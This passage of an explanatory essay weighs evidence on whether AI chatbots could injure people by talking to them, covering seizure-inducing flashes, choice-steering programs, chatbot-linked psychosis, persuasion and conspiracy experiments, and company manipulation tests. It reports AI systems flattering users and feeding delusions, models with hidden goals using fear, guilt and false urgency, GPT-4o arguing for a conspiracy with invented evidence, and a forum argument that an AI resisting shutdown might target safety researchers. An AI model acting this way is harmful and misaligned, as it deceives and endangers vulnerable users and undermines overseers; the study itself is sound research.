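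### Flashes that cause seizures

Flashing images are the clearest case of an input that harms people without persuading them of anything. On 16 December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* showed Japanese viewers about four seconds of rapid red and blue flashes. An estimated 7 million children were watching. Of these, 685 (about 1 in 10,000) went to hospital with suspected seizures and 150 were admitted, according to *Concern of Photosensitive Seizures Evoked by 3D Video Displays* (2020).

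Doctors in Aichi prefecture examined the children brought to one hospital and concluded that 98 per cent of them had suffered a seizure. They estimated that the broadcast caused seizures in 0.02 per cent of children in the prefecture. Three-quarters of the affected children had no history of epilepsy, so neither they nor their parents could have known of the danger, much as a software maker does not know about a zero-day vulnerability before it is exploited.

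The susceptibility behind these seizures is rare and partly inherited. Fisher, Acharya and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Visually sensitive seizures* that light, patterns or colour changes can provoke seizures in up to 1 in 4,000 people. The risk depends on the speed, brightness and colour of the flashes and how much of the view they fill. Lost sleep also raises the risk, as it may for mania. The flashes can provoke a seizure whether or not a susceptible viewer believes the cartoon, likes it or follows the story.

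Far more children reported feeling ill than went to hospital. In *Pokémon Contagion*, Radford and Bartholomew examined reports of more than 12,000 children with symptoms and concluded that photosensitive epilepsy could explain only a tiny fraction of the cases. They argue that the rest fit mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety and expectation spread symptoms through a group. Radford notes in *Cartoon Seizures* that the first accounts of thousands of victims appeared only after the news covered the story and children had a chance to talk at school.

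If this explanation is right, news and gossip about the flashes made many more children feel ill than the flashes did. This case is one of the few pieces of evidence here that involve words. But the words worked by making children worry about a real event, and the symptoms were typically much milder than a seizure.

Seizures also have something like a patch, though it is applied to the broadcast rather than the viewer. Britain and Japan developed broadcasting rules that limit flashing images, and *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that their introduction was associated with fewer television-related seizures in Japan. A 2026 consensus statement, *Visually-provoked seizures* by Fisher, Wilkins and colleagues, notes that software or trained inspectors can identify dangerous patterns, and that some countries require such checks.

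Fisher, Acharya and colleagues mention that in rare forms of epilepsy, thinking or playing a game can trigger a seizure. A written problem could presumably do the same to someone with such a condition. But that would be a seizure in a person with epilepsy, and it gives no reason to think that a sentence could cause a delusion.

### Illusions and altered images

Other inputs work on nearly everyone but have smaller effects. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, and in that respect the illusion resembles a software flaw with no patch. But the viewer no longer believes that one line is longer.

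Flickering light can make healthy people hallucinate. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* (Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reliably produces moving geometric patterns and, occasionally, faces or scenes. One company that sells such experiences reported nine medically important or otherwise notable events in about 3.8 million sessions. That is not a true rate, because the company did not actively look for problems and screened out people with known risks such as epilepsy. Still, a simple input can apparently cause hallucinations in a great many people without making them psychotic. They know the light is causing the patterns, which makes the experience very different from a delusion.

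In the experiment that most resembles hacking, Google DeepMind (2024) tested whether a method of fooling image-recognition programs also affects people. A computer alters an image so slightly that people barely notice, yet a program misidentifies it. Researchers made two altered copies of an ordinary picture, such as one of a vase. A program mistook one copy for a cat and the other for a truck. The researchers showed volunteers both copies and asked which was more cat-like. Neither looked like a cat, and people typically felt that they were choosing at random, yet they picked the copy that the program had mistaken for a cat more often than they would have by chance.

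The effect was small, and no participant came away believing that a vase was a cat. The result matters because the researchers designed the alterations using a machine and then found that they also worked on people. An attacker may therefore not need to experiment on a person at all if a machine resembles that person closely enough.

### Programs that steer people's choices

Two other lines of research tried to control what people do. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced the Choice Engineering Competition, in which researchers designed programs to make people favour one of two options. Each participant made 100 choices and won a cent whenever the chosen option carried a reward. The program controlled when rewards appeared but had to assign exactly 25 to each option, so neither was better overall. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

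The winning program came from Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They guessed that people are drawn to regularity, and their program worked like this:

1. It placed the first rewards on the target side in an easily noticed pattern.
2. As long as the participant stayed on that side, the pattern continued, with slowly lengthening gaps between rewards.
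3. If the participant tried the other side, the pattern broke off and restarted only after they had committed to the target side again.
4. It placed many of the other side's rewards at moments when the participant was unlikely to look there.

People chose the target side 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected without any influence. That is an effect of 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast it with a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how choices appear, which found an average effect of only 0.04 after allowing for unpublished failures. But the results varied widely between people. If the results followed a bell curve, about one participant in eight chose the target side no more than half the time.

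Dezfouli and two colleagues (2020) used a more automated method. They first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a task, then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation. Finally, they tested the adversary on volunteers. In a game similar to the competition, it got people to choose its target about 70 per cent of the time. In a test of self-control, where people had to press a button for some symbols and hold back for others, it arranged the symbols so that people made roughly a quarter more mistakes. In a third task, an adversary influenced how people shared money with a partner. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, was one of the organisations behind the research. Its summary, *AI's influence on human decision making*, urges organisations to learn about the risks of such technology as well as its rewards.

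These experiments show that a program can learn to push people towards a target without using words and without their noticing. But the programs controlled everything participants could learn about the game. In the competition, people who rarely tried the other side found few rewards there and sensibly concluded that it was worse. The program gave them a misleading sample to reason from rather than bypassing their judgement, much like the chatbot in the number puzzle that showed people only examples that fitted their guess.

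The stakes were also tiny. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly won an average of 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for the rest. Someone who could lose a job or a marriage has more reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but may not find it if they have stopped talking to anyone who could provide it.

### Why a brain is harder to probe

Security researchers usually find software flaws by trial and error on a vast scale. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, announced in 2026, found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had missed in 5 million attempts, according to Quillette. Trying 5 million ten-minute conversations on one person would take 95 years without a break.

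The person would also remember the earlier conversations. A tester can restore a program to the same state before each attempt, then change one character and see what happens. A person becomes bored, suspicious or fond of the tester, so later attempts meet a different state of mind. A crashed program also often leaves a precise record of where it failed, whereas a chatbot receives only what the user types and may not be able to tell that someone who types "ok" is frightened.

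Brains also differ from one another. Every server running an affected version of OpenSSL had the same Heartbleed flaw, while a flash that causes a seizure in one child leaves thousands of others unharmed. A person who has become convinced of something strange at two in the morning may also feel differently after a night's sleep and a conversation at breakfast. Software has no equivalent of this recovery. Brooks and some of the patients were losing this protection as they slept less and spent more time with a chatbot.

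The choice-steering experiments partly answer these objections. Nobody can copy a brain, but Dezfouli's team modelled people's behaviour well enough to practise on the model. Melton expects attackers to rehearse on a "digital twin", an AI model of a particular person. But Dezfouli's network only had to predict simple responses, such as which of two buttons someone would press. To help an attacker cause psychosis, a digital twin would have to predict from a person's messages how they would behave as they became ill, even though they have probably never been ill before. Nobody has shown that an AI model can do this.

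An attacker may also not need detailed feedback, because exploiting a weakness that most people share doesn't require knowing much about any one of them. In the competition, the best program that followed a fixed schedule, regardless of what participants did, scored only about five percentage points lower than the winner.

### What a billion users add

A company with a billion users can try each version of a message on different people and keep whatever works best, so it doesn't need to repeat an experiment on one person. This is the best reply to the claim that brains are too hard to probe, but how strong it is depends on what the company is looking for.

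Suppose a company wants to know whether a new phrase raises the share of people who continue a conversation from 50 to 51 per cent. It would need about 39,000 people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With a billion users, it could run more than 12,000 such comparisons at once, each on different people, and learn a great deal within days about what keeps people talking.

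Searching for versions that cause psychosis is much harder because psychosis is so rare. By the earlier estimate for a trial, detecting a version that raised first episodes by a tenth would take about 6.2 million people in each group for a year. A billion users would be enough for about 80 such comparisons a year. The company would also need their medical records, since a chat log does not contain a diagnosis. More dangerous versions would be easier to find but also more likely to attract attention. A message that harmed one person in 100,000 and calmed everyone else would look like an improvement on average.

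Ginis and Klein expect AI systems to get better at predicting whom a message will work on, and when. That would help an attacker look for susceptible people instead of testing everyone. If one user in 10,000 were susceptible, a billion users would include 100,000 such people, enough for an attacker to experiment on after finding them.

A company can also build a system that exploits psychological weaknesses without meaning to. Ginis and Klein use the phrase "optimisation pressure without a central attacker" for systems that learn from billions of interactions which psychological triggers work. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a modest example, because users' clicks had helped to make the model more flattering without anyone intending it. If the behaviour that keeps most people talking also feeds mania in a few, training could strengthen that behaviour with no sign of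 trouble in the company's figures.

### Exploit or slow pressure?

The table compares the reported cases of chatbot-related psychosis with the examples above.

| | Time needed | Who is affected | What results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Seconds | Every server with the flawed version | A leak of data from memory |
| Flashing images | Seconds | Up to about 1 person in 4,000 | A seizure |
| Choice-steering programs | 100 choices | Most people, to very different degrees | A preference for one option |
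| Chatbot-related psychosis | One night to many months | Unknown, but apparently few users | Delusions that vary with the person's history and interests |

The fact that only some people are vulnerable doesn't settle the question, because flashing images harm only a small minority and are still the nearest thing to an exploit that anyone has found in humans. But a flash acts on the brain whatever the viewer thinks of it, while a chatbot's message has to mean something to the reader to have an effect. Brooks kept asking for reality checks, so his judgement was working throughout, but he was relying on bad information from a source he trusted too much.

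There is also no sign that any particular phrase can cause psychosis by itself. ChatGPT wrote "You're not crazy" to two of the patients in the published clinical reports, but friends and therapists also use those words to comfort people. If 100 million people had read a common chatbot phrase and it had immediately made one in 10,000 of them psychotic, there would have been 10,000 sudden cases, and psychiatrists would probably have noticed that the chat logs all ended with the same words.

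There is also no evidence that a chatbot was pursuing a plan. When OpenAI moved to withdraw GPT-4o, many users protested, and some observers took this as proof that an AI could already recruit people to defend it. A commenter in an online discussion of that idea, abramdemski's Shortform, replied that OpenAI had simply tuned the model to please people too much, and that people had liked it. The original poster agreed that this was probably most of the explanation, but maintained that the episode had demonstrated a real capability. Both points seem right, since an accident can reveal a weakness that someone could later exploit deliberately.

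In the documented cases, then, harm seems to have developed gradually, as lost sleep, isolation and the chatbot's agreement built up over hours or weeks, usually in someone already at risk. Even the shortest case, that of the woman who believed she could reach her dead brother, fits this pattern. A single message may matter more in a suicidal crisis, when someone is already close to acting, but its effect still comes from what it means to that person.

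This verdict covers what ordinary chatbots have done so far. It cannot rule out a zero-day, an exploit that defenders have not found.

Slow pressure is also harder to screen for. An inspector can check a cartoon for dangerous flashes because everything that matters is in a few seconds of film. But the same chatbot reply may be harmless to one reader and harmful to another who has been awake for three nights.

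## Could a more capable AI injure people by talking to them?

As far as anyone knows, no chatbot has set out to make a user ill. A more capable AI might be better at recognising vulnerable people and avoiding harm to them, but also better at causing harm if it or the people controlling it intended to.

### Many victims or a chosen one

An AI could harm some of its users by accident, as chatbots may be doing now. It could deliberately harm some people without targeting anyone in particular. Or it could reliably harm a specific person, such as a government minister. The table uses invented rates to show how much these abilities differ.

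| Risk to each person | Expected victims among a billion users | Chance of harming at least one of 100 chosen people | Chance of harming one chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 63% | 1% |
| 9 in 10 | 900 million | Almost 100% | 90% |

A chatbot that harmed one user in 10,000 would be a public-health disaster, but anyone who tried to use it against a particular minister would fail 9,999 times out of 10,000. They would need a chatbot 9,000 times as dangerous to succeed nine times in ten. Someone who would settle for harming any one of 100 employees would probably succeed with a chatbot that harmed one user in 100.

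The table assumes that everyone faces the same risk. If harm were purely a matter of chance, each attempt would add to the risk, and 10,000 attempts at the lowest rate would give a 63 per cent chance of harming a chosen person. But if only one person in 10,000 is susceptible, repeated attempts on anyone else would fail. The documented cases suggest that susceptibility matters a great deal. It also changes, so someone who is safe now may be at risk after a bereavement or several sleepless nights.

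The American think tank RAND has examined what this could mean for national security in a report called "Manipulating Minds". It found 49 documented cases, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports that RAND expects limited harm in the near term, which is unlikely to reach people in key security roles, and is more concerned that an adversary could target specific people whose decisions matter, or that a more advanced AI could exploit the way chatbots reinforce beliefs. The 49 cases were apparently accidental, so they are very little evidence that either could happen.

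### Models that seem to know better

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draw a different lesson from the cases. In their essay *AI induced psychosis*, they say they are worried because chatbots feed delusions while seeming to know better, even though their developers are trying to stop them. They explain that they are not inferring larger future harms from today's small ones.

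Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a man called John. John agrees that it is wrong to flatter someone on the edge of psychosis, and can explain why. Yet he often tells such friends that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should give John great power, even if all these friends were already vulnerable and he was kind to everyone else. They argue that ChatGPT behaves like John. They conclude that training gives AI systems aims that only roughly match what the developers wanted, and expect the mismatch to become catastrophic in a superintelligence.

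This argument would hold even if every patient would have fallen ill anyway, because it concerns the chatbot's behaviour rather than its effects. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about whether an AI could make a healthy person ill. Yudkowsky and Soares claim much less on that point. They note that many of the people in news stories had no history of mental illness and no known risk factors, and call this "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people.

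The comparison with John has a weakness. A person who understands a danger in general will often recognise it when it appears, but a chatbot may answer a general question correctly and still miss the same danger when it develops over thousands of messages. Gemini assessed Allan Brooks's theory sensibly in a new conversation, then went along with it when reporters gave it part of his earlier conversation. Training that rewards agreement can explain this even if the model has no wish to harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this, writing that the models do not seem to be strategic about causing psychosis. They could also reply that nobody intended to train a chatbot to flatter people who were losing touch with reality. This is a good reply, but it supports their view that companies do not fully control their models, without showing that the models can seriously harm mentally healthy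 people.

The absence of known risk factors is also weak evidence, because people hide them and journalists rarely see medical records. The Vanderbilt researchers, who could read their patients' records, thought few of them had been healthy beforehand. Some of the people in the news may not have been psychotic. A trainee psychiatrist who commented on *Folie à Machine*, an online essay about such cases, wrote that the usual examples are not the kind of patients one would expect in an emergency room. Brooks's theory may have been what psychiatrists call an "over-valued idea", a belief that someone holds deeply and out of proportion to the evidence, but that falls short of a delusion.

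The claim that companies' fixes fail is also out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares made it in August 2025, and newer models reinforce delusions much less often. The safer models that Nicholls and colleagues tested even used the relationship built up over a long conversation to help the user, by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that a change of direction would not feel like a betrayal. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that companies would probably get this problem mostly under control while other strange behaviour appeared elsewhere. The improvement therefore does not refute their theory, but it removes one of the observations they offered to support it. A better test of the theory would be whether a model trained to respond well to delusions also behaves well in situations its developers did not anticipate.

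### Should safety researchers avoid chatbots?

A contributor to an internet forum on AI safety argued that a future AI that wanted to avoid being shut down might try to disable or distract the researchers who threatened it, since they would be obvious targets. People mostly don't want to drive their friends mad, but the contributor reasoned that nobody can promise the same of an AI, and urged readers to spend as little time with chatbots as they could.

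The contributor also argued that the longer people spend with a skilled talker, the more influence the talker gains over them. As an example, the contributor's grandparents accepted a free holiday that required them to spend a few hours with a timeshare salesman, and they bought a timeshare despite having publicly promised not to buy anything. Yudkowsky's "AI-box experiment", in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing him, supports a similar point. However, he has never published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot judge how he did it.

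Other forum members objected that chatbots are too useful to give up, and that a tendency to please users explains what the chatbots had done. One thought the danger would exist only in the narrow case where an AI was capable and hostile enough to attack a researcher's mind but unable to do anything more effective, even though companies already let AI systems act outside conversations. Another pointed out that many chatbots began each conversation with no memory of the last, which would make it difficult to influence someone over a long period. That objection has weakened as companies have added memory to their products.

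As a compromise, one member suggested that researchers dealing with a highly persuasive AI could limit the length of conversations, communicate only by text, and have a weaker model rewrite the AI's replies. They could also favor computer code and formal mathematical proofs over prose, because they can check them.

For now, the objectors have the better case. A researcher who avoided chatbots would give up a tool that is useful every day to avoid a deliberate attack, and there is no evidence that any current chatbot attempts one. The compromise would make more sense for someone testing an unreleased model whose aims are unknown. The timeshare story is evidence that a firm intention offers less protection than people expect, but the grandparents lost only money, so it doesn't show that conversation can cause serious psychological harm.

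### AI against human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations, that tested whether an AI can change people's opinions better than a person can. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

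| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They still did worse than the AI, even after coaching in which they practised against it and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

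The gap between the AI and the coached debaters did close when the researchers made the AI write at a person's length and speed. They limited its replies to about 55 words, down from an average of 294, and made it wait a minute and a half instead of replying almost instantly. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims was closely related to how much people changed their minds. Accurate claims were not noticeably more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

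In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, so the AI's advantage extends to what people do, at least when very little money is involved.

Most of the effect on opinions disappeared. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

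An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders, but found that conversations were more persuasive than single messages. The newer experiments used long conversations and more recent models, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### Beliefs about conspiracies

Political opinions are partly a matter of values, so false beliefs are a closer comparison to delusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. The first experiment used an AI with most of its developers' safeguards removed. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for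 the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions.

Large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, although the averages don't show this. Among people whose AI argued against the theory, 16 per cent changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those whose AI argued for it. But participants rated the AI that supported the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This AI also agreed with them more, because they had chosen theories they half believed.

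The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One person was 49 per cent sure at the start that the government was controlling behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft, 99 per cent sure after GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, and 10 per cent sure after the correction.

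When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it increased belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, and was still about as good at reducing belief.

*Just the Facts* (2026) attributes an AI's ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories mainly to relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) suggests that evidence is not always necessary. An AI reduced belief in theories about two crises that had only just happened, when there was little counterevidence. The researchers think appeals to critical thinking may be enough because such new theories also have little evidence in their favour.

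### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers or the participants had chosen beforehand. An AI used to influence someone secretly would have to find its own opportunities. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters who used a specially built assistant for everyday tasks. For some of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

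After eight weeks, the hidden campaign had moved participants' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. One open conversation about basic income moved other participants' opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned. A passing remark was also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more opportunities received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose topics gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Even this cautious campaign made users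 slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

These results are reassuring about a chosen target who uses a chatbot mainly for work, but much less so about someone already in a delusional spiral. Brooks kept returning to his theory, so his chatbot never had to steer the conversation toward it.

### Do more capable models persuade better?

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, think so. They compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people in all. Conversations with an AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, and Chen and colleagues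 attribute the change to general improvements in the models.

Their own ranking complicates this explanation. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, even though xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as well as a leading OpenAI model on a demanding test of expert knowledge. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also cites a large 2025 experiment, which found that the amount of factual information in a reply mattered more than the size of the model or how much it tailored its message to the listener. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues found that one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved people by 0.82 standard deviations and one with DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56, but the margins of error were wide.

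Persuasiveness has therefore probably grown as models have improved, but less predictably than skill at mathematics or programming. It may also have a limit. If an AI persuades people by supplying more claims than a person could, its advantage depends on how much they are willing and able to read, although a more intelligent model could still choose better arguments.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a mind

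The people in these experiments responded to arguments much as healthy people do. They changed their minds when they heard what sounded like good reasons, and changed them back when they heard better ones. After some months most of the effect had gone. A delusion would have been harder to correct. The person who became 99 per cent sure about the aircraft had been badly misled, but gave the idea up after one honest conversation.

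A stronger persuader of the same kind would leave people more misinformed, but there is no reason to assume that enough misinformation eventually causes psychosis. Millions of people hold false beliefs, some for life, without any sign of mental illness. AI's main advantage in the experiments was that it gave people more material to judge, though much of it could be false. There was no sign that it persuaded them by bypassing their judgement.

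But the experiments may miss what makes long conversations dangerous. Most participants had one short conversation and then slept normally. The correction in the conspiracy experiments came immediately, before anyone had left a job or quarrelled with a partner over the belief. It might have worked less well after weeks of isolation and exhaustion.

Persuasion can also injure someone whose mind is working normally. A person may lose their savings because of a false belief, or skip medication on a chatbot's advice, as the 19-year-old attached to "Noah" may have done. The persuasion experiments give good reason to expect that a capable AI could deliberately cause some injuries of this kind. People have already done so, including the former nurse who sought out suicidal strangers online. But he looked for people who were already in danger, which is very different from being able to harm anyone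 he chose. There is no comparable evidence, from people or machines, that words can reliably make a chosen healthy person psychotic.

### What companies define and test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model would cross the threshold for "harmful manipulation" if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

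The definition does not mention psychological injury. A model that made enough people ill by changing their beliefs might qualify, but one that could destroy a single chosen person's mental health probably would not, because the harm has to be on a severe scale. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, meaning that somebody uses the model to manipulate people. A chatbot that feeds a user's delusions without anyone intending it does not fit that description. For biological and chemical weapons, Google DeepMind also tracks a lower level of risk, for harm that is significant but not severe, but it has no such level for manipulation.

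In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its framework tracks. Its tests on psychosis and suicide check whether a model replies carelessly to a person in trouble, but not what the model could do if it were trying to cause either one.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how the company tests for manipulation. They distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people sound evidence and leaves them free to weigh it, from manipulation, which influences people by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". They measured separately how often the model tried to manipulate people and whether it changed what people believed or did.

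In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. Others read cards that favoured one option. In some conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the policy studies, they counted how often it used any of eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and a false sense of urgency. Two others, making people doubt their perception and making them doubt their surroundings, come closest to attacking someone's sense of reality.

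The model used at least one of the techniques in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal. But in the policy studies, the instruction to manipulate did not make the model clearly more effective. In the health studies, the instruction led more people to switch to the supplement that the model favoured, but did not clearly affect whether they would spend money on it or consult an adviser. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a technique that works on everyone.

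The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure serious harm, because causing it would be unethical. The supplements and investment funds were fictitious, and participants risked only a small bonus. Neither passing nor failing tests of this kind therefore shows whether a model could injure someone.

European law is broader in one respect. The European Union's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities if this causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". According to the Act's preamble, such harm includes serious effects on psychological health. A court would still have to decide whether a particular chatbot had caused those effects.

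Without putting anyone at risk, companies could measure how often a model agrees to try to harm people through conversation. Costello and colleagues ran this kind of test with conspiracy theories. When told to argue for one, GPT-4o did so in 97 per cent of conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused.
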